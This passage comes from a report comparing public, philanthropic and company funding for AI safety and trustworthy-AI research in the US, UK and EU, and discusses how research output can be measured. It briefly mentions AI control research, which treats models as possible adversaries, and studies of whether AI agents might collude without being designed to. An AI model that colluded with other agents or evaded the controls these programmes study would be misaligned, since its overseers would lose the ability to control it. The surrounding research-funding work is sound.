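Two lawsuits sought wider relief. Cronan denied the 16 states a temporary order in August 2025, again mainly because claims for the money probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, and the states dropped the case that month. Groups including the American Association of Physics Teachers sued NSF in Washington, where the judge also denied a temporary order. In March 2026 she allowed part of their case to continue, which concerns about 1,600 grants, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026). By September both sides had asked her to decide it without a trial, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation* showed no ruling.

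## What have governments outside the United States funded?

Britain has committed about £94 million since 2023 to three programmes on making AI responsible, safe or verifiable, and it runs an international fund for alignment research. Its newer programmes focus more on the most advanced AI systems than its older ones did. The European Union has made trustworthy AI an official aim of its research spending, but its records show the projects' topics much more clearly than their costs.

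### From autonomous machines to responsible AI

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, first funded research on AI trustworthiness and safety through its Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. The programme covered machines and software that act with little human direction, such as self-driving cars and drones, so it overlapped with NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

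UKRI funded broader research in June 2023, when it awarded £31 million to Responsible AI UK, a large group of universities led by Southampton. King's College London's *King's awarded £5m UKRI funding for AI research* (2023) says the group would study what responsible AI is, how to build it into existing systems and how it affects society, and would give policymakers evidence for new laws. The King's team includes a specialist in digital humanities, a lecturer in AI education and a professor of surgery.

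The four areas that the Federation of American Scientists used for NSF would cover only part of this work. For example, a study of how surgeons use AI advice could matter a great deal to patients without making any model more robust or easier to interpret.

King's received £5 million of the £31 million, so its announcement does not describe additional money.

### Grants for the systems around the models

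The UK AI Security Institute's first grants funded research more on the hospitals, markets and transport networks that use AI than on the models themselves. The government announced £8.5 million for these Systemic Safety Grants at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The first phase opened that October, with £4 million for about 20 projects (UK Government, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*).

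The AI Security Institute received more than 300 applications for grants of up to £200,000 each, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed these to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20, less than 7 per cent of the applications.

Some of the 20 projects are technical. An Oxford team is studying the safety of AI agents that operate a computer, and researchers at Edinburgh and King's are studying how agents compete and cooperate, including whether they might collude without being designed to. Others are about institutions. The University of Nottingham is working out how to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them, and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is studying AI in high-hazard industries.

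The institute also funded work on false information, including a grant to the Alan Turing Institute to study how AI-made disinformation could fuel public disorder after a security incident. Britain awarded this money in 2025, the year NSF cancelled many of its grants on misinformation.

The government said that the remaining £4.5 million would follow in later phases. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* mentions only the first 20 projects, so £4 million is a safer estimate of the programme's funding than £8.5 million.

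In March 2025, the institute opened a Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on problems such as cyberattacks, the misuse of AI, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers anywhere can apply, whereas the lead applicant for a Systemic Safety Grant had to be based in Britain.

Applicants to the Challenge Fund should propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition addresses the worry that public grants pay for work companies would have funded anyway, but it is hard to enforce. Every applicant has a reason to say the project depends on the grant, and the institute cannot observe what would have happened without it.

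The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report that they have reached agreed milestones. This gives the institute more control than NSF has over a standard grant, but a small non-profit may have to pay its staff for a month or more before any public money arrives.

### Safeguarded AI

The largest British programme is Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government created to back ambitious research with a high chance of failure. ARIA has committed £59 million to the programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. That is about £17 million a year, or $23 million at the exchange rate of early 2026. By comparison, NSF's dedicated trustworthiness programmes together came to roughly $21 million a year, including money from Amazon and Open Philanthropy.

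Safeguarded AI started from the idea that people could use a powerful AI system safely without trusting it, if the system had to prove that its output was safe. For an electricity grid, for example, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout compared with doing nothing. An AI system would then propose a controller and a certificate, a mathematical object showing that the controller meets the specification within the model. A small, trusted program would check the certificate.

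This works because checking a certificate can be far easier than finding one. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number *V*(*x*) to every state *x* of a system. At the desired resting state *x*\*, the number is zero. Everywhere else nearby it must satisfy two conditions:

*V*(*x*) > 0 and d*V*/d*t* < 0

The first condition makes *V* like a height above the resting state, and the second makes that height fall over time. A system that starts close enough to the resting state must therefore settle there, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Writing such a function by hand may be hopeless for a grid controlled by a neural network, but another neural network may be able to learn one.

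The proof covers only the model. If the engineers left out one of the ways power lines fail, the power can still go out even though the certificate is valid. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann accepts that trust then depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The plan calls for tools that reveal hidden assumptions and for monitors that compare incoming data with the model while the system runs.

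Much of the early money went to mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. The recipients include independent researchers, two teams in Estonia and one in Italy, so a count of British university grants would miss part of the programme. Searching the project titles for "AI" would find only six of the 22 and would miss, for example, "Philosophical Applied Category Theory".

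Another nine teams looked for places to apply the method. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that Oxford leads two of these teams. In one application, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

### Why ARIA changed course

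ARIA originally planned to give £18 million, about 30 per cent of the budget, to a single non-profit organisation that would train AI models to work with the programme's mathematical tools. It offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals. It then cancelled the competition and put the £18 million into the tools instead.

ARIA explains the decision in *Safeguarded AI*. General AI models had improved faster than the agency expected, so it judged that a broader set of tools would achieve more than specialised AI systems built to use them. The programme had also wrongly assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. It had planned to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI, in which a mathematical "gatekeeper" checks whatever the system proposes. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on such a gatekeeper had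 become less likely.

ARIA also dropped the second phase of its applications work, although the nine existing teams could finish their projects. It now concentrates on cybersecurity. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a call under which teams use AI to write security-critical software, along with machine-checked proofs that the software has the right properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each finished system. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may fund none of them.

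An agency that can move nearly a third of a programme's budget partway through can respond to fast progress in AI much better than one that commits all its money at the start. IARPA's TrojAI programme, for instance, added large language models only in its fifth year. But flexibility can waste applicants' work. Teams prepared bids for an £18 million award that ARIA never made.

The change also affects how much of the £59 million counts as AI safety funding. The original programme aimed to limit the dangers of advanced AI by controlling how people deploy it. The current one mostly uses AI to make other software more secure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety could still include this work, since secure software limits the harm that attackers can do with AI. A definition that covers only research on how AI systems themselves behave would exclude much of it.

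### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the British programme closest to some researchers' concerns about losing control of advanced AI. The UK AI Security Institute launched it on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The institute's grant notice lists two main research questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try.

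Researchers often call work on the first question "control". They treat the AI system as a possible adversary, and their work could produce useful safeguards even if nobody learns how to give a model the right aims. The second question is alignment in the narrower sense, and answering it would reduce the need for safeguards.

Few of the institute's example projects look like ordinary machine learning research. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and incentives shape behaviour. One of their subjects is "memory design". A developer can make an AI agent forget what it has learned, which an employer cannot do with a person, and this may create new ways to influence how the agent acts.

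Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the training process. During training, an optimiser adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors. Many different sets of weights can perform well, and it is hard to predict which one a standard optimiser will reach. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, so researchers should be able to predict how likely each kind of solution is. Silverstein and Ganguli will also test whether they can steer training towards well-behaved solutions.

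A third group studies misalignment in theory. Stanford University's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project in which Benjamin Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce an AI system that poses a catastrophic risk. He is also on a team, led by John Duchi, that studies what data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

The 800 or more applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the 60 winning projects are in eight countries. The timetable in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* allowed one week, from 10 to 17 September 2025, for the first sorting of applications, so staff would have had to sort more than 100 a day. Applicants who passed then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with help from one of the institute's researchers.

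This competition rejected a larger share of applicants early than the Systemic Safety Grants did. About 13 per cent of applicants reached the second stage, and 59 per cent of those won a grant. In the earlier programme, 27 per cent reached the final panel, and 24 per cent of those won. Early rejection spares hundreds of researchers the work of writing a full proposal that will probably fail. However, assessors with a week to read 800 outlines may favour familiar ideas and well-known researchers.

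Most projects were due to last between six months and two years, with one year as the default, much shorter than typical NSF awards. Short grants suit a field where the most capable models change every few months, but a one-year project does not suit a doctoral student, who needs several years of support.

### Did the first round use all £27 million?

Official statements differ on the size of the first round. In February 2026, the UK Government said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that £27 million would be "made available through the fund" and that a second round would open in the summer, which suggests that some of the money was for later projects. The home page of the AI Security Institute's project similarly describes it as "a global fund of over £27 million". By August 2026, however, the Institute was saying it had awarded over £27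 million in the first round alone.

The first round probably used almost all of the fund, which would make both descriptions correct. Sixty grants would have to average about £450,000 to reach £27 million, well within the project's range of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* also says that the company's contribution would pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already approved "in the current round", so the funders were not saving it for a later one. The institute has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

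The announcements do not separate money from computing credits, so some of the £27 million may not be cash. Amazon's cloud computing business is one of the funders, and credits cost a cloud company less to provide than their list price.

At an average of £450,000 per project, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects. The £12 million that partners added by February 2026 would pay for the other 27 or so, including about 12 from OpenAI's £5.6 million ($7.5 million).

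Taking money from AI companies could let them influence which research wins. OpenAI says its grant neither created a new selection process nor affected the existing one, which is plausible because it joined after the reviewers had assessed the proposals. But Anthropic and Amazon were funders from the start, and the rules in *How to apply* allow each funder to score applications by its own criteria. A company could in principle have steered its share towards research that suited it. The institute has not published the scores, so outsiders cannot check whether any company did.

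It is also unclear how much of the fund is public money. Subtracting OpenAI's contribution leaves about £21.4 million from the other backers, public and private. Canada takes part through its AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and Australia through the AI Safety Institute in its industry department. Neither the UK Government nor the UK AI Security Institute gives amounts for the two countries. An international count could easily miss their contributions, because the grants appear under a British programme and many of the recipients work elsewhere.

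HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October, promises the institute an additional £120 million, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. The money is for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards. Most of it will probably pay for the institute's own staff and computing. The institute expects to run further academic grant programmes but has not said how large they will be.

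The same package includes £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, part of which is a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. A careless count of AI safety funding could include this initiative because the words "AI", "risk" and "security" appear throughout its announcement, but the laboratory would only use AI as a tool.

### What the EU's older calls asked for

The EU funds research mainly through multi-year programmes that publish calls for proposals on set topics. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, studied the calls issued between 2007 and 2020 under two of these programmes, the Seventh Framework Programme and Horizon 2020. It did the study for the European AI & Society Fund, a philanthropic fund that supports civil society groups. *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI* reports as its main result that only 30.3 per cent of the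 calls related to AI mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics.

The Eticas figure is a share of calls, so it is not comparable with the 10 to 15 per cent for NSF's computing directorate, which is a share of money. A call qualifies if it contains a single sentence on privacy, and in that respect the figure overstates how much research the EU funded. It could also miss some research, because a call for vehicles that keep working in bad weather may lead to robustness research without using any of the three words.

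Timing partly explains the low figure, because the EU's expert group published its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI only in 2019, near the end of the years that Eticas studied. But privacy and ethics were familiar subjects long before then. Applicants also had to pass a separate ethics review regardless of what their call for proposals said, although that review checks how researchers carry out a project and does not fund research on safer AI.

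Eticas argues that the EU should have included trustworthiness in every call for proposals instead of treating it as a separate subject. If trustworthiness has its own calls, researchers funded through other calls may ignore it. But applicants could satisfy a requirement in every call by adding a paragraph, as they could with a compulsory statement at NSF.

A second complaint, from Eticas, is that more than 20 per cent of the EU's AI calls were for technology without a clear area of application, which it sees as a failure to direct AI towards the public good. This complaint is weaker than the first, because some of the most useful safety research also lacks a clear area of application. A method that detects when a model's input is unlike anything in its training data could help in a hospital, a car or a bank, and its inventors don't need to choose one in advance.

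The study also found that the EU checked whether projects had fulfilled their contracts but did not assess the projects' effects on society and the economy. Universities and research organisations received 73 per cent of the money in the two programmes, so companies received a small part.

### Robust and explainable AI in Horizon Europe

The current programme, Horizon Europe, runs from 2021 to 2027 and has calls devoted to trustworthiness. CORDIS's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)* describes a 2024 call for AI that works in imperfect conditions, recognises when conditions are too bad for it to continue, and explains its conclusions in a way that is meaningful to the user.

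This call named generative AI as a central problem, unlike NSF's call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems a year earlier. It said that existing methods usually could not explain the output of generative models, and that this output sometimes contained made-up facts. Applicants had to measure their progress against benchmarks and, where appropriate, include social scientists who could address racial and gender bias. The call allowed a tolerable loss of accuracy in exchange for greater robustness.

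The list of suitable methods was very wide, including new model architectures, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and systems that combine learning with logical reasoning. A team could use almost any of these to make AI more capable and mention robustness as a benefit. NSF's 2023 call had a rule against such projects.

The CORDIS text includes neither a budget nor a number of projects, so it shows what the EU wanted to buy but not how much of it. The same is true of HaDEA's *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026), from the EU agency that manages much of this research. In June 2026 it presented six running projects:

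| Project | What it is developing | Where it will test the results |
|---|---|---|
| AIXPERT | A platform of AI agents that makes different models explainable and accountable | Health care, recruitment, manufacturing, education, creative industries |
| EXTRA-BRAIN | Neural networks that imitate the brain and learn from few examples | Robots, digital finance, telecommunications |
| FAITH | A way to assess trustworthiness from data preparation to daily use | Seven fields, including transport, media and health care |
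| HumAIne | A design for AI that works together with people in changing conditions | Health care, farming, industry |
| TRUMAN | Defences against attacks on a system's security, privacy and fairness | Marketing, IT security, finance, health care |
| TURING | Generative AI that respects the laws of physics | Nuclear energy, particle physics, weather research |

FAITH and TRUMAN are plainly about trustworthiness, and there is a good case for including AIXPERT. TURING is more doubtful because its main purpose is to predict physical systems better, although a weather model that obeys the laws of physics will be more reliable. EXTRA-BRAIN aims to produce explainable AI as well as networks that need less data and energy. An analyst following the Federation of American Scientists' rules would probably classify both TURING and EXTRA-BRAIN as capabilities research. If so, an American-style count would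 exclude a third of the projects that HaDEA chose to illustrate trustworthy AI.

All six projects will test their results in several industries, whereas NSF's grantees more often concentrate on one kind of machine or one mathematical problem. Trials in places such as hospitals and factories can reveal faults that benchmarks would not, but a team that has to organise seven trials has less time for basic research. None of the six projects is mainly about the long-term control of very advanced AI, which is the subject of the Alignment Project.

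### Why the EU's totals are unreliable

Two published counts of projects across all the EU's AI research differ. Science|Business' *And the winners are* (2024) used the subject labels in CORDIS to count 489 AI projects in Horizon 2020 and 297 in Horizon Europe by March 2024, or 786 in all. The European Research Executive Agency, which manages only part of the EU's research, reports more than 1,200 AI projects since 2014, worth over €1.7 billion.

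The agency's count covers a longer period, but its method probably explains more of the difference. The agency searched titles, abstracts and keywords for over 50 AI terms, and it included projects that merely use AI tools. It considers only half of the 1,200 projects potentially very relevant to AI research. About three-quarters belong to a scheme that trains doctoral students and young researchers, and many therefore support people more than particular technologies.

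Science|Business's total of €57.7 million for the 297 Horizon Europe projects cannot be right. The same article reports Horizon Europe AI grants of €41.1 million to six organisations in Portugal, the Netherlands, Greece, Spain and Germany, and €20 million to Lithuania, which add up to more than €61 million. A misplaced decimal point might be the cause. A total of €57.7 million would mean only €194,000 per project, while €577 million would mean about €1.9 million, a believable size for research that several institutions share.

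Neither count measures how much money went to trustworthiness research. Applying Eticas's 30.3 per cent to the €1.7 billion would be meaningless, because the percentage is a share of calls and the €1.7 billion is a sum of grants. A better estimate would start by adding up the EU's contributions to projects funded under calls such as "Explainable and Robust AI", counting each project once. The analyst would then read a sample of the remaining AI projects to find trustworthiness research funded under other headings.

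Some of this funding comes under headings that have little to do with AI. The European Research Executive Agency lists SOLARIS, which studies how deepfakes spread and affect democracy, and AI4POL, which helps European regulators monitor AI in areas such as finance. Both are relevant to a count of research on AI's harms, but neither mainly aims to improve an AI model.

### The main programmes compared

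The amounts in the table are commitments, and some of the money is still unspent. Adding the rows would count some commitments twice, because UKRI and ARIA also support the Alignment Project.

| Programme | Years | Amount | Awards | Main topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI UK | From 2023 | £31 million | One, shared by many universities | Responsible AI and its effects on society |
| Systemic Safety Grants (UK), first phase | From 2024 | Up to £4 million | 20 | Risks where hospitals, markets and other systems use AI |
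| Safeguarded AI (UK) | 2024–2027 | £59 million | 22 for theory and 9 for early applications, plus others | Mathematical proof of safety, now mainly for cybersecurity |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | From 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | No total published with the call | Misuse of AI and attacks on it |
| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | From 2025 | Just over £27 million, partly private | 60 | Alignment and control of advanced AI |
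| Explainable and Robust AI (EU) | 2024 call | Not stated in the call text | Not stated in the call text | Reliable and understandable AI, including generative AI |
| All AI projects at the European Research Executive Agency | Since 2014 | Over €1.7 billion | Over 1,200 | AI of every kind, including its use in other fields |

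## What results do the records show?

Public records show what researchers publish with government grants much better than what the grants achieve. The 11 projects that won NSF's first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards in 2023, worth $10.9 million in total, are a useful test of this because they share a subject and a starting year. By February 2025, two of the teams had listed nine published or accepted papers between them. Their final reports to NSF were not yet due in early December 2026.

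### What funders record

NSF runs a public repository of papers from its grants, searchable by award number. A paper may be listed there long before readers can open it. For example, the record for *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, a paper about a fallback controller similar to the Illinois project's, gave 15 August 2026 as the date the content would become public.

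NSF's award records can also list publications, but many do not. *NSF-Scify* (Rao, You and colleagues, 2025) collected 412,155 awards made between 1970 and 2024 and looked closely at 16,042 in materials science. Only 2,953 of these, or 18.4 per cent, had linked publications, and none had more than four. NSF records mostly began to include publications in 2014, so awards with no linked publications may still have produced some. A maximum of four papers is also low for grants that last several years, so even the records that list papers are probably incomplete.

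CORDIS, the EU's database, lists each project's publications and deliverables, which are the reports, software and other items that the partners promised in their contract. A listed deliverable shows that the partners submitted it, but not whether anyone used it. The EU's checks on its older AI projects did not cover use either. In Britain, the research councils ask grant holders to report regularly on papers, software, patents and later funding, and publish these reports in Gateway to Research. The reports cover more than papers, but they depend on what researchers choose to say about their own work.

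### How analysts link papers to grants

Researchers usually thank their funders at the end of a paper and give the award numbers. The commercial database Dimensions uses these acknowledgements to link papers to grants, as Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rise of Large Language Models*. The method works on a large scale, but readers can't tell from an acknowledgement how much each funder contributed.

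*HaloScope* (2024) shows why it is hard to trace a result to a single award. The paper presents a way to detect when a language model has made something up, using answers that nobody has labelled as true or false. The method estimates which answers are false from patterns in their numerical representations, then trains a classifier on those estimates. The acknowledgements list two NSF awards, grants from the research offices of the US Air Force and Navy, a philanthropic fund, gifts from Google and Meta, and a fellowship from the trading firm Jane Street. One of the NSF awards is probably the University of Wisconsin-Madison's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems award, since Sharon Li, who leads that project, co-wrote the paper.

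If each of these eight sources counts the paper as its own, the paper appears eight times in their combined total. Splitting the credit equally solves that problem but gives the safety award an eighth of a paper whether it paid for most of the research or for one conference trip. Researchers with a progress report due also have a reason to credit a grant with papers that had little to do with it.

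Award numbers can change too. The record for Augusta University's part of *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, a project with the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, lists $270,913 and runs from December 2023 to November 2026. FindGrants, a grant-search service, has the same abstract under award number 2612141, with an end date in July 2027. No reason is listed for the new number, but NSF may issue one when an investigator moves to another university. A search for the original numbers would miss any paper that acknowledges only the new one.

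Papers are also only part of this project's planned output, which included a formal language for stating safety requirements, software that checks whether neural networks meet them, tests on small self-driving cars, and new teaching material. Such plans are common. Rao and colleagues sorted 833 planned activities from 120 NSF awards and found that 16.8 per cent concerned experimental techniques and tools, while 12.8 per cent concerned training and courses. A tool may also lead to a paper, but a count of papers doesn't measure whether hundreds of engineers use the tool or whether a safety standard later adopts the method, which may happen years after the final report.

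### What the 2023 safety awards have produced

The public account of each project's outcomes is due 120 days after the grant ends. For a three-year award that began in October 2023, the account is due in late January 2027. Augusta's is due at the end of March. Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* runs until 30 September 2027, so its account is due in January 2028. Until then, the most detailed evidence comes from the teams' own presentations at the programme's February 2025 meeting.

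Hovakimyan and colleagues, who lead the Illinois and South Carolina project, listed seven papers published or accepted and two in preparation. One of the two in preparation was about the project's central idea, the "safety tube", a region calculated in advance from what the fallback controller can handle. The finished papers included work on flying a small drone in strong winds and on three-dimensional maps that show their contents as more certain than they are. Another described a way to turn a single video into an interactive environment that runs in a web browser. A count of papers doesn't show that some of the seven are much closer than others to the safety guarantee that NSF paid for.

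The team from Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State had two papers accepted and one under review, according to Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Systems*. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average reward. If one robot always scores 10, and another scores 20 half the time and crashes for a score of 0 the other half, the averages are the same. The team's method estimates the whole distribution of rewards, so it can tell the two robots apart and choose the one that never crashes. In mathematical terms, it looks for the settings *θ* that minimise

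*ρ*(*Z*<sub>*θ*</sub>)

where *Z*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the uncertain result of acting with those settings and *ρ* is a measure of risk that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

The team had proved that its learning algorithm converges and had tried it on two simple standard problems. But all three papers it listed were about drones that can keep flying after bumping into things, and the team had not yet combined the drone with the algorithm. The list appeared on the slide about experiments, so it may cover only that part of the project.

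The Wisconsin research includes more on generative AI than NSF's summary of the award suggests, as the summary did not mention language models. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild*, presented three lines of research, including one on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They also cited a 2025 paper by Li and others on how models that handle both text and images fail on unfamiliar inputs. Based on NSF's summaries, only two of the 11 projects were about generative AI, but the research itself brings the number to at least three.

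The evidence for other projects is less direct. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies how to design a controller by trying it on many randomly varied versions of a system. Two of its four authors, Nikolai Matni and George Pappas, are investigators on the Pennsylvania and Berkeley project, according to *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (Matni, Pappas and Recht, 2025). Matni also gave a talk with almost the same title at the February meeting. The paper is therefore probably a result of the project, but an acknowledgement of the award would be better evidence.

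The ASSET Center's agenda lists a talk for the Harvard project called "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking". A watermark is a hidden signal that marks text or images as AI-made, and a strong one would survive any attempt to remove it without spoiling the content. Showing that this is impossible could save funders of detection research from paying for methods that cannot work, but a count of new tools would not include such a result.

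### Papers per million dollars

The two publication lists show how a figure for papers per million dollars could be calculated and how easily it changes. Arizona State's record lists a $750,000 award, and the two accepted papers come from the university's part of the research. By the February 2025 meeting, 17 of the award's 48 months had passed, so the university had used about $270,000 if it spent the money evenly. The whole project, across three universities, could have received up to $1.5 million under the programme's rules.

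| Money counted | Amount | Accepted papers per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona State's estimated spending by February 2025 | $0.27 million | 7.5 |
| Arizona State's whole award | $0.75 million | 2.7 |
| The whole project, at the programme's maximum | $1.5 million | 1.3 |

The highest figure is nearly six times the lowest, although both count the same two papers. If the Illinois project received an average award of $990,000, its seven papers would amount to 7.1 papers per million dollars. The Illinois team was not necessarily more productive, because its list covers the whole project and the other project's list may not.

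Dividing the nine papers on the two lists by the funding for all 11 projects gives 0.8 papers per million dollars. This is a minimum because it leaves out everything the other nine teams published. Open Philanthropy probably provided a quarter of the whole programme's money. If it provided the same share for these 11 projects, counting only public money would raise this and any other per-dollar figure for the cohort by a third.

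Properly calculating citations per million dollars requires the award number and amount for every university in each project, all the papers that acknowledge those numbers, and citation counts taken on the same day. NSF's databases hold the amounts and many of the papers. The teams' lists contain no citation counts, so they can't be used for this calculation or to identify the best-known result. Those counts have to come from an outside index.

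Papers on language models usually attract more citations than papers on control theory because more people work on language models. Even a complete, raw citation count would therefore favour Wisconsin over Illinois, regardless of which did more for safety. Comparing each paper with others from the same field and year would reduce this bias.

### What would have happened without the grant?

Reviewers try to choose teams that are likely to do good research, and such teams often publish well even without a particular grant. If funded teams produce more papers than unfunded ones, the grants may have helped, or the reviewers may have picked the better teams.

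One paper on the Illinois list, the one on overconfident maps, may have had little to do with the grant. It appeared at ICRA, a robotics conference, in 2024. Submissions were due in September 2023, and Arizona State's award from the same programme began on 1 October. If the Illinois award started at about the same time, the team submitted the paper before any of the money arrived. In that case, the grant may have paid for revisions or travel, but not for the original research.

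A better method compares applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. Suppose reviewers score proposals out of 100 and the funder can support those scoring at least 80. A team with 81 is probably much like a team with 79, apart from the grant. If the teams just above the cutoff later publish noticeably more, the grant is the most likely reason. The comparison fails if officials can move favoured applicants over the cutoff. At NSF, program officers do not have to follow reviewers' scores exactly, so an analyst would have to allow for the exceptions.

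This method needs many applicants close to the line. Suppose an analyst has ten teams on each side, and the number of papers per team has a standard deviation of five. The margin of error for the difference between the two groups is then

1.96 × 5 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 4.4 papers

An increase of three papers per team from a grant would probably go undetected. An NSF programme that makes nine to 11 awards a year is therefore too small to evaluate this way unless the analyst combines several rounds.

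The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is more promising for this comparison because it rejected 41 of its 101 shortlisted applicants. With the same spread of results, comparing all 101 would cut the margin of error to about two papers, but it would also include teams far from the funding cutoff, which may differ in quality. Some rejected teams will have found money elsewhere, so the comparison would measure how much the grant added to the funding they could get anyway, which is arguably what a funder most needs to know.

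Outsiders cannot make this comparison for either programme, because neither NSF nor the institute publishes reviewers' scores or the names of rejected applicants. It is unclear whether either has made it internally. Universities hold some of this information. Qian and colleagues obtained about 1,600 NSF proposals and 4,100 NIH proposals, including rejected ones, from two large American universities. Their data show which proposals won but do not seem to include scores, so an analyst could not tell which rejected proposals came close to being funded.

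A funder planning a new programme could avoid the problem by holding a lottery among proposals that reviewers rate about equally. The winners and losers would then be similar on average, even in ways that reviewers can't see. The funder would have to follow both groups for several years and measure more than papers. For safety research, it could test their methods on the same problems, as IARPA did for trojan detection.

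NSF terminated grants in 2025, and courts restored some of them. Whether a court restored a grant depended more on where the researcher worked than on how good the project was. Comparing later papers from restored grants with those from similar grants that stayed cancelled could therefore also show what the money added, at least for subjects such as fairness. Comparing cancelled grants with the ones NSF kept would be less reliable, because NSF did not choose which grants to cancel at random.

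### What language models do to the evidence

Since 2023, many researchers have used language models to help write their grant proposals. This affects the abstracts that analysts use to sort grants, and possibly the number of papers that follow. Qian and colleagues studied about 57,000 NSF awards and 74,000 NIH awards that started between 2021 and 2025, and confidential proposals from two universities.

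Qian and colleagues estimated language-model use from word choice. They had an OpenAI model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and compared how often each word appeared in the original and rewritten versions. They used the differences to estimate what share of the sentences in later abstracts a model had written or changed. Among grants starting from 2023, the share was close to zero in one group of abstracts and around 10 to 15 per cent in another. The main results were similar when they repeated the analysis with Claude, Gemini and Llama.

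Abstracts with more language-model use differed less from those the same agency had funded the year before. This result comes from comparing proposals by the same researcher, to separate the effect of language models from differences between people. Among NSF awards, moving from low to high use (from the 25th to the 75th percentile) went with a fall in distinctiveness of about five places on a scale of 100, compared with about four at NIH.

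Qian and colleagues tested whether language models had only made the abstracts' wording more alike. They measured the distinctiveness of the 2021 abstracts before and after the rewriting and found almost no difference, so the projects themselves seem to have become more like those the agency had recently funded. The study does not show that the models caused this change, because researchers may turn to a language model more often when they are proposing a safe, familiar project.

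At NIH, high use was associated with a funding probability about four percentage points higher and about 5 per cent more papers, but the study found no clear increase in papers among the 5 per cent most cited in their field and year. At NSF, the study found no significant association between high use and either funding success or the number of papers.

The NIH result is a reason not to treat more papers per dollar as better value, because the extra papers were mostly not the influential ones. The NSF result is only partly reassuring, because the study measured language-model use in proposals, and a researcher who wrote a proposal without a language model may still use one to write papers. Qian and colleagues also cite earlier research that found sharp increases in the number of preprints as language models spread. Faster writing could therefore explain part of any rise in NSF papers per dollar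 after 2023, even if the rise is unrelated to how researchers wrote their proposals.

The study counted papers up to November 2025 from grants that started in 2023 and 2024, so it covers only the first year or two of output. Qian and colleagues suggest that language models have so far sped up writing more than research. That may not hold for newer grants, because AI agents can now do much more of the research.

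Sorting awards by their abstracts raises a related problem. If proposals increasingly resemble what an agency funded the year before, the abstracts for a new safety programme may look like those for the previous one. A count of topics would then show little change even as the research moved on, as it did at Wisconsin. The applications for the 2023 safety awards are probably less affected than later ones, because fewer researchers were using language models then. Comparing those applications with abstracts from 2026 would mix changes in research with changes in how people write about it. Reading a sample of the resulting papers would help separate the two.

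## How does public money compare with philanthropic and company spending?

In 2025, philanthropists spent several times as much as governments on the safety of advanced AI, and AI companies probably spent at least as much as philanthropists. Across all work on trustworthy AI, governments may have outspent philanthropists. The philanthropic totals come mostly from published grants. Outsiders can only estimate what companies spend, and the high estimate is about six times the low one.

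### What philanthropists gave

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on LessWrong, covers 11 funders. It is meant to count only their giving to AI safety, and many of its figures are best guesses from public information. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which is financed mainly by Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
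|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund financed by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
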